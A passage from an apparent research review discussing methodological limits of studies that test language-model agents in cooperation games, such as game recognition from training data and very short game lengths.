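Models may also recognise the game and repeat advice from their training data instead of working out the incentives. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026), two players divide $100 between themselves and a public pot. One model identified this as a classic scenario often called a "Public Goods Game", although the instructions don't name the game. Tewolde and colleagues reduce this problem by leaving out the names of the games and labelling the actions with neutral codes. Their models nevertheless did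 best in the prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because it is simple or appears so often in the training data.

Most of the games are also very short. Zhu and colleagues told agents that the donation game would continue indefinitely, but the reported scores imply that it lasted eight rounds. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) varies both whether contributions are public and whether agents know when the game will end, which are two of the most important conditions for reputation. But it includes only three ten-round games for each of its 36 combinations of conditions. Rare mistakes have little chance to do damage in short games. At the 1 per cent error rate used earlier, more than half of 15-round games between four agents will contain no mistakes.
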